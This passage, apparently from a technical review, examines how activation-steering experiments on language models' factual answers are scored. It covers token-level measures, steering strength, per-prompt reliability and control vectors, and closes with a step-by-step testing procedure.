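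A correct first token, or even a correct name, doesn't guarantee that the rest of the text is true. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to change the topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level of their summaries. At steering strengths above 2, the models first invented facts that suited the steering direction, such as happy events that weren't in the source article. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with that direction. The larger models' text deteriorated less.

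Errors also appeared at lower strengths. The researchers counted contradictions of the source article in 25 summaries per setting:

| Model, steered for sentiment | Strength −1.5 | Unsteered | Strength +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 3 | 1 | 4 |

These counts are too small to rule out chance in any single comparison, though all four comparisons differ in the same direction. For the larger model, scores based on similarity to a reference summary were stable as steering varied from −1.5 to +1.5, so they did not reflect the extra contradictions. One summary at +1.5 said Finnair "was praised" for its response to the crash of flight MH17, although the unsteered summary described criticism. The same summary said both that the airline continued to fly through Ukrainian airspace and that it had decided not to.

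Braun and colleagues weren't steering factual answers, and a one-word reply leaves little room for such errors. But these errors matter if the vector stays on while the model explains its answer. The experimenter then has to check the explanation too, because measuring the first token can't replace that check.

### How three studies score steered facts

Researchers who steer factual answers have often chosen to score the text. Chang and Yasin (2025), in *Fusion Steering*, began with 500 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, and kept the 260 that Gemma-2-2B-IT answered incorrectly. For each question, they showed the model the true answer with an explanation and recorded its average activation r at each layer. They then gave it the question alone and changed each activation a to

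a + βγ(r − μ),

where μ is the average activation at that layer during the new run. The researchers describe γ as the steering strength and β as a weight for blending steered and original activations, but the two only appear multiplied together, so this is ordinary steering with a single strength.

One version used the same strength at every layer. The other used separate strengths for early, middle and late layers.

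| Score | Unsteered | One strength | Three strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token overlap with the true answer of at least 0.5 | 20.4% | 37.3% | 43.5% |
| Combined score of at least 0.6 | 3.5% | 16.2% | 25.4% |
| Fully correct under a stricter grading scheme | 0% | 9.2% | 13.1% |

The combined score gives equal weight to token overlap and a grade from 1 to 5 assigned by the model Mistral Small 3.1. The questions were selected so that every unsteered answer was wrong, yet a fifth of those answers passed the overlap test, so overlap alone accepts far too many wrong answers. The combined score also counts an answer with complete overlap and the lowest grade as accurate, since 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 just meets the threshold.

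One question asked for the episode in which a contestant joined a television show. The correct answer was 7, but the steered model wrote "77777". Target rank would count this as a success because the first token is correct, but the grader gave the text the lowest grade. Both steered versions produced more answers with that grade than the unsteered model did.

A bigger problem is that Chang and Yasin derived the steering vector from the true answer. They also tried five settings for each question and chose among them using a score based 70% on overlap with that answer. Their results show that activations can carry an answer into the model, which is different from helping the model recall a fact it already stores.

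Farahani and colleagues avoided this by using a general vector. They built it from 7,642 examples covering 27 relations, subtracting the average activation on relevant contexts from the average on irrelevant ones. In their main test, the prompt stated a false answer, and they used the vector to make the model recall the true one instead. They also reversed the vector to make models copy false answers that the models would normally ignore. They kept only questions for which a model could produce both answers.

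Their main scores are exact match, which requires the generated answer to equal the expected one, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared tokens. On PopQA, a collection of questions about entities, these were the highest exact-match scores across layers when the vector was added at the false answer's tokens:

| Model | True answer recalled, strength +30 | False answer copied, strength −3 |
|---|---|---|
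| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| OLMo-2 (1B) | 25% | 15% |

Although copying scored lower than recall, the title describes it as easier to induce because it needed a tenth of the strength, raised perplexity less, and worked when the researchers steered other parts of the prompt. Recall returned only when they steered the false answer's tokens. The researchers needed to check perplexity because F1 was often high at strengths of ±100, where the quality of the text collapsed.

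Farahani and colleagues also traced the probabilities of the true and false answers through the layers, but only for questions whose subject and answers were single tokens. The probabilities therefore cover a narrower set of facts than the exact-match scores, probably those with shorter and more common names.

Manev studied questions with several valid answers, such as the nationality of someone with two citizenships. A model's most likely answer may differ between English and German. The steering vectors were meant to make Gemma 3 12B answer English prompts as it would answer German, Spanish or Bulgarian ones. Manev sampled ten answers per question at each of two temperatures, used GPT-5.1 to convert them to a standard English form, and treated the frequency of each answer as its probability.

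Manev rejected token probabilities as requiring too much computation. That is reasonable when the possible answers are unknown, but scoring a short list of known answers takes only one run per answer. Ten samples also give coarse results, because the measured frequency can change only in steps of 0.1.

The study reports two scores. One is the share of samples that give answers favoured in the target language. The other is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the steered answers and the model's answers in the target language. This distance is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and lower values are better.

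| Target language and way of building the vector | Distance, unsteered | Distance, steered | Share, unsteered | Share, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian, differing answers only | 0.583 | 0.504 | 0.662 | 0.755 |
| Bulgarian, identical answers included | 0.484 | 0.473 | 0.779 | 0.750 |
| Spanish, identical answers included | 0.423 | 0.433 | 0.778 | 0.796 |

The scores agree in the first row and disagree in the other two, where the changes are small. Each row covers about 25 subjects, so those small changes may be noise. The scores can also disagree without noise because the distance, unlike the share, depends on how the samples divide among all the answers.

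Steering also affected facts that needed no correction. With a third Bulgarian vector, results got worse for 182 subjects and better for 36 at the higher temperature. Sampling noise alone should produce roughly as many improvements as declines. Telling the model to answer as a typical person from the target country caused much less damage and matched or beat steering on many of the main comparisons.

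None of the three studies reports all four next-token measurements, and only one reports any of them directly:

| Study | Target rank | Target probability | Margin | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Yasin | No | No | No | No |
| Farahani and colleagues | No | Yes, for single-token answers | No | No |
| Manev | No | Estimated from sampled answers | No | No, but a related distance between answer distributions |

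Their results therefore can't show how often a success at the first token becomes a correct written answer.

### Predicting success from entropy and KL

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) tested whether signals inside a model predict the quality of steered text. They steered two Gemma 2 models towards nine concepts, such as London, anger and weddings, and had the models write 30 tokens after "I think". They varied the steering strength, the source of the steering vector and how they applied it, which gave 1,152 conditions.

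One signal was the branching factor, the exponential of the entropy:

branching factor = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i)).

One signal was the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. In the five-token toy model, this number is 2.7 without steering, 2.2 after Edit A and almost 5 after Edit C, which flattened the distribution. For the other signal, Jafari and colleagues converted the steering vector into a distribution over tokens, then used KL divergence to measure how much closer to it steering had moved the model's activations. This is different from the KL divergence between unsteered and steered outputs.

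Two models, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash 2.5, graded each text for the concept and for coherence, and the product of the grades was the score to predict. A regression model trained on 70% of the conditions gave these results on the rest:

| Judge | Share of variance explained (R²) | Average error, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.053 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 0.54 | 0.087 |

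The signals carry some information about the scores, but about half of the variation in the scores remains unexplained. Steering strength was also an input, and the paper doesn't report how well strength alone would predict the scores. The regression used signals from all 30 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the first token is enough to predict success.

The scores also depend on the judges. In a separate comparison of 72 conditions, the two judges largely agreed about which texts were better, with an intraclass correlation of 0.78, but Gemini's average score was 0.40 and ChatGPT's was 0.22. A fixed threshold for success would therefore give a different success rate for each judge. No human graded the texts, and two models can share the same mistakes.

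The entropy result may not apply to factual questions. Jafari and colleagues expected good steering to preserve or raise the branching factor, which makes sense for free text about London, where many continuations are suitable. A factual question has few right answers, so a vector that makes the model more certain of "Canberra" should lower the branching factor, as Edit A did.

A similar experiment on factual answers could usually do without model judges. The experimenter would record the four measurements at the first token, let the model finish its answer, and compare the text with a list of accepted answers, checking unclear cases by hand. Fitting the prediction on some relations and testing it on others would show whether a margin of +1, for example, means the same for capitals as for authors.

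## How averaging, steering strength and controls affect the verdict

A steering vector that produces the right answer at one strength can produce a wrong one at twice that strength, so the choice of strength can determine the verdict whichever score is used.

### How more strength can undo a correct answer

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove how token probabilities change with steering strength in a simplified model. The model stores one vector per prompt and converts it into logits with no layers in between. They assume that the model has learned its training probabilities exactly, that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and that each prompt contains tokens from only one concept.

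For each token i, let M(i) be its average log-probability on prompts that express the target concept, minus its average on the other prompts used to build the vector. Steering then adds αM(i) to the token's logit, plus a constant that cancels in softmax. As α increases, the token's log-probability changes at the rate

M(i) − Σ Q(j) M(j), where the sum runs over every token j.

The sum is the average of M under the steered distribution Q. Stronger steering moves more probability towards tokens with a high M, so this average keeps rising. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average, peaks when the average equals its M, and then falls. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining probability, and eventually they have all of it.

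The argument also covers any vector added just before the unembedding matrix, with w(i) · v in place of M(i), if the model doesn't rescale the result. So if a vector favours cities in general, and another city benefits from it more than the target does, enough strength will produce the wrong city. Suppose a vector adds 2α to the logit of "Canberra" in the toy model, 3α to "Paris", α to "Sydney" and "Melbourne", and nothing to "the":

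| α | Probability of Canberra | Probability of Paris | Margin | Pairwise difference to Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 | 0.012 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.559 | 0.206 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 0.464 | 0 | +2 |
| 4 | 0.265 | 0.720 | −1 | +3 |
| 6 | 0.047 | 0.952 | −3 | +5 |

The model answers "Canberra" only when α is between 1 and 3. An experimenter who tried only α = 4 would find the same rank and margin as without steering and might discard a vector that works at half that strength. A score for naming any city would miss Canberra's decline, because the total probability of the four cities keeps rising. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their model the target concept's total probability always rises with steering strength, even though most of the concept's tokens eventually become less likely.

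In a real transformer, very high strength also reduces the prompt's influence on the answer, because the model rescales its final activation before computing the logits. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that if the steering vector is added at every token position, the logits approach values that depend only on the vector as α grows. The model would then give the same answer whether the prompt asked about Australia, New Zealand or the chemical symbol for gold.

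The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models, from a small GPT to models with several billion parameters, using twelve traits and topics such as joy, lying and mathematics. They plotted the probabilities of tokens that had become very likely at a strength of 200. Most of these probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. Because the researchers selected tokens that were likely at that strength, the plots don't show how much of the vocabulary follows this pattern.

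The tokens that became most likely usually fitted the concept, but not always in the intended sense. When the researchers steered towards lying, one of the ten most likely tokens was "truth". The share of sampled texts that expressed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most likely token.

None of the twelve concepts is a factual answer, so the drift to a wrong city is a prediction of the theory, not a measured result. The closest evidence on facts is Birardi and Paulo's swap towards Oklahoma, which produced the right city only after they reduced the steering strength. Detecting such a case requires measurements at several strengths.

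The strength at which a token's probability peaks also depends on the prompt. If one question needs α between 1 and 3 and another needs 4 to 6, no single strength produces the intended answer to both. The average curve would make the vector look weak on every question, even though each has a strength that works.

### What the slope of the curve hides

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, summarised the curve with one number, which they called steerability. They ran each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and averaged the pairwise logit difference over the test prompts at each strength. Steerability is the slope of the best-fitting straight line. If m(α) is the average at strength α, the least-squares formula for these seven strengths reduces to

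steerability = Σ α × m(α) / 7.

A positive slope means that the vector generally pushes towards the wanted answer, but it doesn't show where on the curve the push occurs. These two invented vectors both have a steerability of 1:

| α | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector 1 | −2.5 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Vector 2 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

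Vector 1 puts the target ahead at a strength of 1.5. Vector 2 makes the target less likely at negative strengths and never makes it more likely at positive ones. The two vectors have equally good slopes, but Vector 2 is useless to someone who wants the model to write "Canberra".

The result at α = 0 has no weight in the formula, so the slope doesn't depend on how far the target trailed before steering. Effects that are the same at α and −α also cancel, including damage that a vector does equally in both directions. Steerability uses the pairwise difference, so it doesn't account for a third token either.

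The slope also depends on the length of the vector. If the response is linear, doubling the vector's length doubles the steerability, although halving α would undo the change. This matters when comparing datasets, because Braun found that the behaviours easiest to steer tended to have larger differences between their positive and negative activations.

An experimenter can partly predict the slope without running the steered model. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models on 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance of the activations within the positive and negative groups. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 across models, so it could help an experimenter choose which vectors to try first. But the tests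 used multiple-choice questions, and the ratio predicts an average slope, which may describe few individual prompts.

### Prompts that resist steering or move the wrong way

Suppose vector X raises the margin by 1 on every prompt, while vector Y raises it by 5 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the other half. The average gain is 1 for both. The table gives the share of prompts on which the target has a positive margin after steering:

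| Margin before steering, on every prompt | Vector X | Vector Y |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| +2 | 100% | 50% |

Vector Y does better when the target starts far behind and worse when it starts close behind. In the last row, where the target already starts ahead, vector Y turns half of the right answers into wrong ones.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared steering vectors built from seven kinds of prompt. All seven had a positive effect on average, but the effect on individual samples varied widely and was often the opposite of what was intended.

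Braun measures reliability by the share of samples that are anti-steerable, meaning that steering lowers their logit difference. Across his 36 datasets, this share tended to be lower when the individual activation differences used to compute the steering vector pointed in similar directions. A fall of 0.01 counts the same as a fall of 5 in this measure, so it is worth reporting the sizes of the falls too.

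Tan and colleagues found that features of the question unrelated to the behaviour can contribute substantially to the variation in how well a vector works across inputs. For example, a vector might make the model more likely to answer "A", which would help when the wanted option is "A" and hurt when it is "B". A vector for "Canberra" could have a similar bias if all the texts used to build it ended with a city.

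*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) presents a method that adjusts the steering strength to each prompt. The paper reports direction accuracy for individual datasets, which appears to be the share of prompts whose logits move the intended way. Over ten behaviour datasets, direction accuracy averaged 74% for this method and 49% for ordinary contrastive activation addition. Even with the adjusted strength, 22% to 34% of the prompts in each dataset didn't move as intended.

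The exact shares call for some caution. The paper defines its logit difference as the original logit minus the steered one and maximises it. Taken literally, this would reward steering that lowers the logit. The method also samples five strengths and evaluates each by the change in logit difference. If it does this on the same prompt it is later scored on, it has an advantage over a method with one fixed strength.

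Raising the steering strength doesn't always help on prompts where steering fails. Becker and colleagues found that extreme strengths improved the logit-difference scores but made the text drift from its meaning.

An experimenter can show all this by publishing the change in margin for every prompt, or at least its 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Other useful figures are the share of prompts whose margin fell, the share whose margin crossed zero in each direction, and the number of prompts for which at least one tested strength works. The last figure is an upper limit on how often steering could work in practice, because choosing the best strength for each prompt requires knowing the answer.

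The average change in margin still needs a confidence interval, which should be calculated from the change on each prompt. Suppose margins have a standard deviation of 4 across 64 prompts, both with and without steering, but the changes have a standard deviation of only 1. Treating the two sets of margins as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about ±1.39 around the average change, while using the per-prompt changes gives about ±0.25. If the average gain were 0.5, only the second interval would exclude zero.

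A paired bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the average without assuming a particular distribution. The experimenter draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps each prompt's steered and unsteered results together, recalculates the average, and repeats this many times. If the test set contains several paraphrases of each fact, the experimenter should draw facts instead of prompts, because results for paraphrases of the same fact are not independent.

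### What control vectors of the same size reveal

Shih, Winnicki and Darve provide a reference point for steering results in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They applied function vectors, which Todd and colleagues built from attention heads to represent a task, to prompts whose examples had shuffled answers. The tasks were converting verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating from English to Spanish in a Llama model.

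For the reference, they ran the same prompt with correct examples and copied its final-token activation into the shuffled run, at the chosen layer and every later one. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts for each model. Their score for any other intervention is

normalised effect = (average gain from the intervention) / (average gain from the reference patch).

The gain is called a change in margin, but it is a change in the pairwise difference between the target and one alternative. A score of 0 means no average improvement, and a score of 1 means as much average improvement as the reference. The score can exceed 1 because the reference isn't an upper limit.

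| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the reference patch, in nats | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Normalised effect of the steering vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Length of the vector, compared with the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Normalised effect at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Normalised effect of patching one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |

The natural change is the median distance between the activations of the shuffled and correct runs at the steered layer. The vector achieves a larger share of the reference gain in Llama (82%) than in Qwen (54%). Multiplying these shares by the reference gains gives the raw gain, which is slightly larger in Qwen, at 2.40 nats compared with 2.18 in Llama. Readers need both measures to compare models, because the normalised one shows only how much of the possible effect the vector achieved in each model.

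The vectors did almost nothing at the natural length. Such a large vector could change the answer just by disrupting the model, so the researchers compared it with other vectors of the same length:

| Vector, all at the same length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Three structured comparison vectors | 0.612 to 0.665 | Between −0.316 and 0.085 |
| Random vector | 0.175 | Between −0.316 and 0.085 |

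In Llama, only the task's own vector worked. In Qwen, all three structured vectors worked at least as well, and the random vector produced about a third of the effect. Without these controls, steering would have looked like an equally clear success in both models.

Two of the structured control vectors came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so they may have carried information about the task. The third was the function vector of a different task, so its success in Qwen is the main evidence against specificity. It may have succeeded because adding any large structured vector stops the model from following the misleading examples, which would lower the score of the wrong alternative.

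For a vector that promotes "Canberra", useful controls of the same length would be several random vectors, a vector built in the same way for another capital, and one for a false answer such as "Perth". A single random vector could do well or badly by luck. If the real vector were no better than a random one, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of beating all of 20 random vectors.

Even a vector that beats its controls may not make the model recall the fact in its usual way. When Shih and colleagues subtracted the vector a few layers after adding it, its task-specific effect disappeared. They therefore see no evidence that the vector quickly sets up a lasting representation of the task. They also changed which labels stood for the answers. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering didn't reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the old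 words.

The same paper describes an intervention that passes a stricter test. The researchers trained a model to track a state through a series of moves and write it down after each one. They then altered the model's internal record of one written state without changing the text. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state on 80% and 91% of items, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind, so the model was using that state to compute.

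An experimenter could adapt this test to facts. Suppose a vector makes the model name Perth as the capital of Australia. With the vector still on, the prompt "The ocean nearest to the capital of Australia is the" should produce "Indian" if the model now treats Perth as the capital. If it produces "Pacific" or "Perth", the vector has probably made the word "Perth" more likely without changing which city the model treats as the capital. The experimenter should first check that the unsteered model completes "The ocean nearest to Perth is the" with "Indian".

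These results cover one task in each model, and the researchers chose tasks and layers where steering worked well. The results show that a large gain can come from an activation unlike the model's own, but not how often this happens. None of the tasks involved factual answers, and a low normalised effect from patching one layer doesn't rule out a natural representation spread over several layers.

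### How results vary between models

Steering that succeeds under controls in one model may still fail in another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested function vectors and a related method, task vectors, on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. A task vector replaces the activation at one layer with an activation from a prompt that contains examples. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital.

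The researchers steered each model on prompts without examples and compared its accuracy with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table gives the share of model and task combinations that reached each level:

| | Half of five-example accuracy | 90% of it | All of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 52% | 28% |
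| Task vector, best layer found | 69% | 35% | 16% |

With default settings, more than half of the combinations recovered less than half of the accuracy that five examples gave. Searching for better settings helped a great deal, so a single failure at default settings is weak evidence that steering can't work in a model.

The researchers acknowledge that the figures after the search are too high. In a model with 32 layers, trying every layer with eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads gives 2,048 settings, and they took the best score on 50 test pairs. If every setting had a true accuracy of 50% and their errors were independent, the best one would score about 74% by luck. Real settings make similar errors, so the actual inflation is smaller. Testing the chosen setting on new prompts avoids it.

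The capital-city task shows that settings don't transfer between models. Todd and colleagues built their vector for GPT-J from ten attention heads. In Mistral 7B v0.3, the function vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half of the model's heads. A researcher who used only ten heads in Mistral would have concluded that the method doesn't work on capitals there.

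Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that explained which models responded to steering. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Instruction-tuned models did better than base models with function vectors but worse with task vectors, so the ranking of two models can depend on the steering method.

They also found that a scoring error had exaggerated the success of DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by comparing token probabilities at the final layer with those at an earlier one. The original study had treated DoLa's raw scores as log-probabilities. On LLaMA 7B, this gave true answers a share of 0.64, up from 0.41 without DoLa, but the corrected calculation gave only 0.52. With the largest Qwen 2 model, DoLa lowered the share from 0.63 to 0.46.

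### A procedure for testing a factual vector

The following steps deal with most of these problems.

1. **Fix the answers.** Before steering, list the accepted answers with all their spellings and first tokens. Decide which other answers should change with the fact and which should stay the same.

2. **Separate the prompts.** Use one set to build the vector, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third for the final test. When testing a general method, keep all paraphrases of a fact in the same set. For a vector aimed at a single fact, use different paraphrases in each set.

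3. **Draw the whole curve.** On the second set, increase the strength from 0 until the output breaks down or stops depending on the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest excluding everything beyond that point, then choosing the strength with the greatest effect that stays within a limit on lost quality. For facts, the limit could be a maximum loss rate on neighbourhood prompts.

4. **Run the final test once.** Use the chosen settings on the third set, with the unsteered model and control vectors of the same length. Repeat the whole procedure for each model, including the choice of settings.

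5. **Compare methods at the same level.** Adjust the strengths until both methods bring the target to rank 1 equally often, then compare the answers lost and the off-target KL. Alternatively, match the KL and compare the successes. If vector A fixes 40% of wrong answers and loses 3% of right ones, while vector B fixes 55% and loses 14%, neither is clearly better. If a stronger A also fixes 55% but loses only 8%, A is better at that level. Prompts on which a method never reaches the target count as failures and stay in the results.

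6. **Report every measurement before and after steering.** Give paired intervals for the averages and publish the results for each prompt, so that readers can check for the disagreements between scores that point to a particular kind of failure.

| | On prompts that should change | On prompts that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Target rank | Share of prompts with the target at rank 1 | Share on which the target wrongly takes rank 1 |
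| Target probability | Starting and final values | Any rise where the target is wrong |
| Margin | Distribution of changes, and the share crossing zero each way | How far the right answer still leads |
| KL divergence | Target and off-target parts, with the direction stated | Total, with the direction stated |
| Answers | Fix rate | Loss rate for each group of prompts |
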